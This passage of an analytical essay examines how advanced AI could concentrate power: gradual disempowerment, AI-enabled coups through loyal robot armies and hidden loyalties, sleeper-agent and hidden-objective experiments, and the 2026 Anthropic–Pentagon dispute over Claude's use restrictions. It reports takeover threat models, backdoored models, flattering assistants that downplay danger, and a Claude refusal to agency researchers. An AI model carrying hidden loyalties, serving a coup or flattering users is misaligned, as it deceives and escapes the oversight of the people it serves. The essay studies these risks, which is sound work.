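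Davidson finds it even harder to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their users did not want. A leader with honest and very capable AI advisers would learn in time that he was about to lose power. There are few such leaders, so they could agree to stop. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster from misaligned AI.

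Kulveit and colleagues had argued that competition would displace anyone who held back. Davidson answers that rivals who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate. Suppose two powers each gain 3 a year while both keep people in charge of their AI. If one removes its human checks, it gains 5 that year, but the other then copies it and both gain only 1 a year after that. Neither gains by removing them first as long as both value next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. But if one year's head start were enough to defeat the other side for good, the loser could not retaliate, and neither power could safely hold back. So the disagreement depends a good deal on how fast AI improves and how long a lead lasts.

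Davidson also tries to make the strongest opposing case. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their models, and several competing blocs of countries. The AI systems do not seek power but are not quite faithful either. Customers like flattering assistants that play down the danger, and people who prefer the truth use AI less and fall behind. Letting machines spend resources on their own aims gradually becomes respectable. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts it would last, because millions of capable AI systems could be working on making AI more faithful in the meantime.

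His criticism does not weaken the case that democracy is under threat. He accepts that states could lose their reason to care about citizens, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials without anyone seizing it. If those few people also lost control to machines, it would matter enormously to them, and perhaps to the survival of the species, but less to voters, who would already have lost their influence.

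In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three losses. He discusses AI systems that actively seize power and sets gradual routes aside, but his terms apply to both. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer have any influence over how civilization develops. Citizens of a rich oil monarchy may be dominated without being incapacitated. In Davidson's world of a few surviving leaders, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because even a single dictator's whims count as human influence. A country may therefore be undemocratic even if humanity is not disenfranchised.

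Bales's example of a basketball coach also bears on whether handing decisions to AI must be bad. A good coach has great power over the players but does not disempower them, because they accept that power and it serves them. Davidson makes a similar case for well-aligned AI, which he thinks would govern better than selfish and incompetent people. The comparison works as long as the players can leave the team. If citizens could never take a decision back from the AI, or from whoever had set its aims, they would have only its good behaviour to rely on.

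### How far is AI like oil?

One standard definition of a rentier state, which Ross quotes from Hazem Beblawi, has three conditions: foreigners pay the income, it goes straight to the state, and only a few people take part in producing it. Income from AI may come to meet the third condition. It does not meet the first two, because AI companies sell to customers at home as well as abroad and keep the money until the government taxes it.

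If Andersen and Ross are right, the second condition matters most. While foreign companies kept much of the profit, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries did. They became less likely to do so once governments took the profit for themselves. AI companies that kept their profits might threaten democracy by buying influence, but the government would still depend on its taxpayers. It might stop depending on them if it adopted the usual remedy for lost wages, which is to tax AI heavily and pay citizens an income. That policy would relieve citizens' poverty, but it would also create the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

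Economists have proposed that oil states pay the revenue to citizens first and then tax part of it back, so that the government has to ask citizens for money. The same could work for revenue from AI, and it would at least let citizens see how much money is involved. It would not restore citizens' leverage in the model above, because the government could stop the payments.

AI may also yield less profit to capture than oil does. Oil is profitable because it costs little to pump and only some countries have it. AI has no single source, and if many companies offered equally good systems, competition would pass most of the gain to customers through lower prices. Ross found no harm to democracy from food exports, partly because farming yields little of this kind of profit. AI could be more like farming than oil in this respect, although farming still needs workers.

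Voters still have the legal power to raise taxes on capital, take public shares in AI companies or forbid some uses of AI. The evidence from oil gives no strong reason to think that established democracies lose this power when they receive large oil revenues. But in all those democracies people still had jobs, and governments still needed soldiers. Nobody knows how long people would keep the right to vote if they no longer had work or military service to withhold.

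### From coalfields to data centres

Who had the coal and iron that Russell wrote about depended on geology, but compute is manufactured, so any rich country could in principle build some. In practice, the supply depends on very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of those that run AI. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta own many of the largest data centres.

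Each of these companies could obstruct the others, but none could do the whole job alone. Haldane hoped that this kind of interdependence would give workers an advantage. Here it helps companies and the governments that can give them orders. The United States and the Netherlands, for example, have restricted what their firms may sell to China.

Compute also goes out of date. A government that seized an oilfield in 1973 could go on pumping for decades, but the chips in a seized data centre would be ageing within a few years, and the government would need the suppliers' goodwill to replace them. Most countries are therefore unlikely to repeat the takeovers of the 1970s with AI, which leaves more power with the few governments that can put pressure on the suppliers.

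Models that anyone can download limit what the leading companies can charge. Suppose the best model saves a business $100 on some task, a free one saves $90, and both cost the same to run. The owner of the best model can then charge at most $10 for it. If the free model saves only $40, the owner can charge up to $60. The gap therefore matters a great deal to the companies that make the models, but less to the owners of the data centres, because customers have to run the free model on somebody's chips too. If a free model caught up with the leaders, much of the profit would go to the data centre owners, unless they competed hard with one another.

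## Automated armies and the AI-enabled coup

Governments have needed people to fight as well as to work. To win a large war, a ruler had to enlist great numbers of ordinary men, and some political scientists think those men got the right to vote in return, and that the rich were taxed more heavily. Soldiers can also refuse to help someone seize power. A ruler with an army of machines would not have to offer such concessions, and the machines might obey even an order to help him seize power.

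### Cheap weapons and large crews

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945) that despotism tends to follow when the best weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, because a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical, and rifles, muskets and hand grenades democratic. He thought the musket, which almost any country could produce, had made the American and French revolutions possible.

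The atomic bomb required an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell therefore expected a few huge states to avoid using it on one another and keep ruling their own peoples indefinitely. He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but might also have brought back barbarism.

Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule, and some have been large. Britain and France built the bomb and remained democracies. The armies of the two world wars also used very expensive weapons, yet many countries extended the vote during those wars or soon after. The rule accounts for a weapon's cost but not for the number of people needed to use it. A battleship in 1916 was very expensive, but it needed a crew of about a thousand. In the autumn of 1918 German sailors refused to put to sea, and within a fortnight the Kaiser had abdicated.

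The two measures give opposite results for drones. A drone that a small workshop can build is a democratic weapon by Orwell's rule, but one person could command a million autonomous drones with hardly anyone else's consent.

### Conscripts, votes and taxes

Mass armies are fairly recent. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives averages for the years those countries were at war.

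| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They credit the railway with making mass armies possible. Earlier armies lived off the land, and Napoleon's had to keep moving partly to avoid starving. Trains could feed millions of men in one place, so governments began to conscript the middle classes as well as the poor. Armies grew after 1859, when railways first mattered in a war, and shrank after about 1970, when guided missiles let a country strike accurately from far away. The French Revolution made surprisingly little difference to army size. The evidence is weaker for missiles than for railways, because the countries that bought missiles may have already wanted smaller armies.

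This research explains the size of armies but not what soldiers gained from serving. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) theorize that conscripts fight badly when they see no benefit to themselves, so a government that depends on them has to give them a reason to try.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested two versions of the idea. Governments might give conscripts the vote as a fair return for risking their lives, and so should grant it mainly during a war. Or rulers might fear a revolt by large numbers of armed men, and so should grant it just after a war, when the troops are home and free to turn on the government. The data covered 1,371 country-years, excluding countries where all men could already vote, and governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only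 in wartime, which favours the first version. Conscription had no effect on votes for women, whom hardly any country conscripted, or on other democratic reforms.

Forty-seven extensions is a small sample for separating two explanations. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found robust evidence that the threat of revolution widened the vote in Europe from 1820 to 1938, and some evidence that war did too. Both explanations could be right if rulers widened the vote out of fear of revolution in peacetime and because they needed soldiers in war. Ingesson and colleagues also allowed for income from oil and minerals, because a state with such income can do without its citizens as taxpayers and may also be able to do without them as soldiers.

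The evidence on taxes is stronger. In the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 to 77 per cent in the United States, from 21.9 to 72.5 per cent in Canada and from 2 to 50 per cent in France, according to figures from *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) quoted by Michigan Radio. The paper, by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, linked such rises to mass warfare, and not to universal suffrage or left-wing governments. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), also by Scheve and Stasavage, found the same for inheritance taxes. The countries most desperate for money to fight wars were not the ones that taxed the rich most. In a Stanford News interview, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve attributes the rises to a belief that it was fair to take more money from the rich when the poor were sending their sons to war.

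Democracies acted on that belief more than other countries did, so the vote mattered. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the resources to prevent it. Military service seems to have given ordinary people a strong claim, but they still needed some political power to enforce it.

People don't necessarily lose their rights when states stop conscripting them. The United States ended conscription in 1973, most of western Europe did so after the Cold War, and everyone kept the vote. Top tax rates did fall, in the American case from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, though governments had other reasons for cutting them. But these countries replaced conscripts with paid soldiers, who could still disobey orders.

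### Why soldiers join a coup

Few coups involve much fighting. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains them as a coordination problem. Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana's. He argues that most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding a war inside the army and staying off the losing side. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do, so plotters seize the radio station early to make their success look certain. Generals can also shape these expectations by calling meetings and giving orders openly, which is why they succeed more often than sergeants.

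A small calculation shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose an officer would lose 10, on some scale of misfortune, by joining a coup that fails, and 6 by resisting one that succeeds. If p is his estimate of the chance that it succeeds, joining costs him 10(1 − p) on average and resisting costs him 6p. He joins when

6p > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.625.

If every officer puts the coup's chance of success at 0.5, they all stay in barracks and it fails. A confident broadcast that raises their estimate to 0.7 would lead them all to join, and the coup would succeed even though none of them had changed his mind about the government.

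The men who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 had nearly every advantage. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his villa in Crimea, announced that he was ill, and sent hundreds of tanks into the capital. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. The vice-president's hands shook at the plotters' televised press conference, and the state evening news showed Yeltsin on the tank.

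An officer watching could see that the plotters were unsure of themselves and assume other officers had noticed too. Some tank crews moved over to defend the parliament, where tens of thousands of people had gathered. The commanders who were supposed to storm the building kept finding reasons not to start. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but the assault never came, and on the third day the defence minister ordered the troops out.

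Singh attributes much of the coup's failure to bungled publicity. Others give more credit to the crowd and to Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected two months earlier. These explanations are hard to separate, because an officer who knows that his colleagues would hate to fire on a crowd has good reason to expect the coup to fail.

### Three ways to do without the soldiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if the soldiers were machines. The danger here is an outright seizure of the state, unlike in Hadshar's scenario where elections continue but a council of officials and executives makes the decisions. AXRP's interview with Davidson about the report, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), also begins with how people stage a coup without AI.

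Elites used force or the threat of it to carry out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The authors think AI could weaken this protection in three ways.

AI systems might become openly loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one example, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The makers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots will sometimes obey illegal orders from the president. In Singh's terms, such a force has no coordination problem, since no robot needs to guess what the others will do.

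AI systems might also have a hidden loyalty. Someone senior in an AI company could have a system trained to serve him secretly while appearing to serve everybody. If AI systems then did most of the work of building their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems that an army had bought, and inspecting the final product might be too late.

A few people might also have the best AI to themselves, which would be dangerous even if every soldier were human. By one estimate, an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person by 2030, if such systems become as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, about five times as many as an employee, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Whoever controlled them could plan, persuade and design weapons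 on a scale that no government could match. And if most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could influence what each officer believed about the others, as the Moscow plotters tried and failed to do through television.

In 1992 Alberto Fujimori needed the Peruvian army's tanks to close the congress, and Montesinos later filled the top military posts with his old classmates to keep the army's support. A leader with an automated army that reliably followed his orders could close a congress without soldiers' support or loyal officers.

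### What exists and what is a forecast

According to the April 2025 paper, all three dangers required AI far more advanced than anything then available, but some of the parts exist now.

| Part of the argument | What people have built or observed | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden loyalty | Models that researchers trained to conceal an aim | Aims that a well-equipped auditor could not find |
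| Passing a loyalty on | Companies use AI to help build AI | Successors built with almost no human review |
| Exclusive access | Companies use new models internally months before releasing them | A lead so large that nobody else can check the leader's work |
| Loyal armies | Armed drones that need people to command and maintain them | Robots that fully replace troops, in large numbers |

Two experiments suggest that a model's hidden aims can be hard to remove or detect. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's workings and training data found the objective, but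 the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

So auditors with enough access can find hidden aims, at least of the kind that researchers could produce in 2025. Nobody knows whether methods for hiding loyalties will improve faster than methods for finding them. An auditor whose AI is much weaker than the company's could fail even if loyalties are easier to find than to hide.

More has to happen for the forecast about armies to come true than for the others. Robots must improve as well as software, and a military must then decide to buy them.

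### Rules for machines and their commanders

The first proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to obey the law above any single commander, so that a military system would refuse an illegal order whoever gave it. A more tentative proposal is that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human troops to put down any rebellion.

The hard cases are those where people disagree about what the law requires, as they usually do in a constitutional crisis. The machine could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writer far too much power. It could defer to a committee or a court, but if every weapon obeyed the judges, they could take over the state themselves. Nobody fears this from a supreme court today, because soldiers would ignore an absurd ruling. The machine could also judge for itself, but a clever lawyer might then find a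 loophole nobody had foreseen. The paper doesn't choose between these options, but recommends testing the rules in advance on an enormous number of awkward cases, including absurd ones.

Commanders need limits too. An army could keep its human officers and give each a small group of machines, so a general would still need other people to move a large force. Or orders to large groups of machines could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Either arrangement would restore some of the need for human cooperation that Amodei feared losing when he warned of too few "fingers on the button". Both would slow an army down, which generals will dislike if their opponents accept no such limits.

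They also want armies to buy from several suppliers, so that no single company could corrupt the whole force. The benefit depends on how much of the force would have to be corrupted for a coup to succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each supplier independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupted.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least a third of the force is corrupted | Chance that at least two-thirds is |
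|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% |
| Three equal suppliers | 27% | 3% |

Having three suppliers is much safer than having one if a coup needs most of the army, but more dangerous if a third of it is enough. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when nobody else intervened, so the other two-thirds need to be able to tell what is happening and be ready to act. If all three suppliers designed their weapons with the same company's AI, the second row of the table would be no better than the first.

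Finally, the paper recommends that independent auditors have full access to models and training data, and that companies share their most capable systems. It proposes releasing AI that helps with strategy to the public where possible, and otherwise giving it to employees, auditors, the legislature and every major party. Hacking tools would go first to the people who defend important systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, but more than one part of government would oversee it.

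The paper argues that even a leader strong enough to stage a coup could not remove all of these safeguards alone, since a government cannot by itself rewrite the terms on which it bought a company's AI. It also argues that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came up, so preventing easy chances helps. Since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to try, even powerful people have a reason to agree to limits now.

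### "Many hands"

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the constitution for its AI model, Claude, which it published in January 2026. The document describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic argues that people who grab power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

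The comparison with soldiers is weak because copies of one AI model are likely to obey or refuse together. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, and each decides alone. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A hundred copies of one model share the same training, so if there is a 5 per cent chance that the training makes them refuse the order, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them refuses. In practice, soldiers' decisions are not fully independent, because they watch one another, as they did in Moscow, and copies of a model may respond differently to different wording. But good training could also make every copy refuse at once, which no human army has ever done. The result depends mostly on the company, because it controls the training.

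The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company allows for specialized ones that do not fully fit it. A military customer is likely to want a specialized model.

In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI commits more broadly to not letting people use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life, and says humanity should remain in control of how AI is used. These commitments would rule out much of what a coup requires, but they aren't based on the argument about helpers.

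Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic goes that far. OpenAI tells its models not to act as self-appointed law enforcers, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorization, because the model's judgement may be poor and someone could trick it with false evidence. This caution is reasonable, but it gives up a check that human helpers provide, since they can expose wrongdoing as well as refuse to take part. Montesinos's bookkeeper brought him down by taking a videotape out of his office, which achieved much more than refusing to keep his accounts would have.

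### How likely is any of this?

Armed forces adopt new equipment slowly and test it for years, and they have particular reason to be careful with a weapon that might turn on them. Officers also have an interest in resisting, because a force that obeys the president directly would need few generals. The paper accepts that militaries will be cautious but predicts that competition between countries will weaken their caution, especially during a war or when one seems close. It adds that a coup would not need a fully automated army. This is a fair reply on how much automation a coup would take, but it doesn't settle how soon armies would reach that level. If robots arrive gradually over twenty years, legislatures will have time to see the problem and act.

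Rival forces can also watch one another, and many rulers have kept a presidential guard or an armed police for this purpose. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), found that such counterweights make a coup more likely to fail, although creating a new counterweight can provoke the army into attempting a coup. Conscription seems to do less. After the Second World War the American general George Marshall called the citizen-soldier the guarantee against a "group of schemers", but Ingesson and colleagues found no evidence that conscript armies protect democracies from coups. AI counterweights would help only if the rival forces used systems with different origins, because otherwise one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect them all.

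A coup leader also has to govern afterwards. Fujimori had tanks and popular support in 1992, but foreign pressure still made him restore a congress. The Moscow plotters had no way to deal with a crowd they were unwilling to shoot. The paper suggests that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working once AI can replace the strikers. That would take an automated economy as well as an automated army, and there is no reason to expect both in the same year. If the army came first, someone could seize the capital with machines and still need people to run the power stations, and those people could bargain. Singh's officers would be less of an obstacle, because machines that obey one person would follow his orders whether or not the public accepted him.

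The plotter might also be deceived about his own weapons. If AI systems have aims that their makers failed to notice, a coup that relies on them could succeed, and the leader could then lose control. According to the paper, such a coup might well work for a time. The risk of losing control gives an ambitious but careful person a reason not to try, but it doesn't protect the rest of the population if he tries anyway.

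They want governments to watch AI companies more closely, so that no executive can build a private source of power. They have most trouble with the objection that a president could abuse any power to inspect, approve or take over an AI company, since they also list heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup. They recommend spreading oversight among the legislature, the courts and outside auditors, and writing contracts that let the company and the government each veto dangerous uses. They would also avoid merging the leading companies into one national project unless it were necessary to reduce other dangers. A single project might be safer from foreign spies, but nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work.

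These rules are sensible for a government that accepts them. But a contract binds a government only as far as the courts will enforce it and the company can afford to lose the government's business. Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this in 2026.

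## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military AI?

In 2026 the US military wanted permission to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. By late November each side had won in one court. The case files show in unusual detail who controls a new military technology when its maker and the government disagree.

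### The contract and the two refusals

Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions of Claude made for national security work. In July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

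Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. But they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

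Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each refusal. The company thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights. Better models could remove only the first objection. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, neither restriction had affected a single government mission. If so, the dispute was about what the military might want to do later.

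### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private production for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it.

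Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both men allowed the department six months to replace Claude.

The formal decision of 3 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter he received covered only the use of Claude in work for the department, and did not affect most of Anthropic's customers. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, had written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

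### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it |
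| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked | In force |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work while both restrictions were in place. It had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute became public, and its only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements.

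The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later dropped. Once the department has its copy of the model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what users type into it. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

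Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the majority in Washington, asked only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse some tasks is a way of manipulating it. RedState reports that he therefore considered the risk a "certainty", however noble Anthropic's intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malice.

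Judge Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. The agency in one incident was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, the department said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Press reports in the case file identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

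On the evidence in her order, Judge Lin was right that Anthropic had done nothing resembling sabotage. The majority was asking whether a model might refuse at a bad moment, but any model trained to refuse anything might do so, including those of Anthropic's competitors. If the ruling stands, an official could find a similar reason to exclude almost any AI company he or she chose. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may extend a law associated with hostile suppliers to American companies whose restrictions the government dislikes.

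Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

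Meanwhile, the government still had some interest in Anthropic. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying the company's newer model, Mythos, in April.

### What the rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone. Judge Lin's order does not set out OpenAI's terms. Hegseth's January instruction would put an "any lawful use" clause into new contracts with every AI supplier. He told Amodei that no other supplier had ever raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was trying to get Anthropic to give way, so his remark is not the best evidence of what the others had said.

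Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

One company's refusal has little effect if another will do the work. In March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. That gave Anthropic some leverage, but only until the Pentagon could install a replacement.

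Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies could supply a system for some disputed use, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If punishing one company frightens the others, so that each has only a 40 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse falls to under 3 per cent. The government can ignore the companies that refuse as long as enough others agree, as Montesinos could with Peru's legislators but not with its broadcasters.

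### The argument for elected officials

Voters can remove a president whose judgement they dislike, but they did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another may refuse to help defend a country where its owners have no investments or whose government they dislike. A president elected on a promise of some lawful military policy would then need the permission of several companies to carry it out. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter an important technology creates a danger even without intending sabotage.

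Someone also has to interpret the restrictions, sometimes in the middle of a battle. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but someone would still have to decide what counted as a breach of that policy. A general cannot look inside the model to see what it will refuse. The fear that an army's AI might secretly serve its maker is also serious, and people who worry about automated coups share it.

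This is a strong case for letting the military buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and Judge Lin left it free to switch. The case for punishing the company is much weaker, because the constitution under which voters give a president authority also protects people who refuse him and say why.

### The argument for a supplier's refusal

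"Any lawful use" is a poor limit when the law predates the technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it had bought phone location records, including Americans', and did not think it needed a warrant to search them. A few analysts could make only limited use of such records, but AI could combine them with other purchased data and public posts to build a file on every citizen before any court or legislature had considered whether to allow it. Amodei wrote to the department that existing surveillance law did not address what AI makes possible.

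The executive branch's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and in intelligence work they often decide in secret. People cannot sue an agency if they do not know it is watching them, and voters cannot hold officials accountable for a programme they have never heard of. A supplier can make the question public by refusing, as Anthropic did. If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks who might have refused an order (the "many hands" of Anthropic's constitution for Claude), the people who make it may be among the few left who can refuse.

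Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor". Companies would then stop writing safeguards that a future secretary might dislike.

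This kind of check depends on the conscience of a company that has investors to satisfy and can change its mind. Anthropic's surveillance restriction also protects only Americans. The most serious weakness is that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and cannot see how the department uses Claude. Claude's training may make it refuse some requests, but the department and its contractors test each version before using it and can reject one that refuses too much. The contract would therefore restrain officials who keep their agreements or fear that a colleague will expose them, but not those who are willing to cheat and can keep it secret.

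### Leaving it to Congress

A third view is that Congress should settle the matter, rather than Hegseth or Amodei. Its members are elected and can debate in public, and a law would bind every supplier and every later secretary. It would also address the complaints about both private vetoes and outdated law.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military needs. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore leaves most of the decision to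 the department.

Legislators have tried to regulate parts of both subjects. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted by 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. The Senate did not vote on it. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Neither bill would have settled the dispute over Claude, since the first does not cover the analysis of data the government already has and the second covers only nuclear weapons. The bills show that Congress can draft such limits, but a president can veto them, and legislators would still have trouble finding out whether a secret programme complied.

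### Who controlled Claude?

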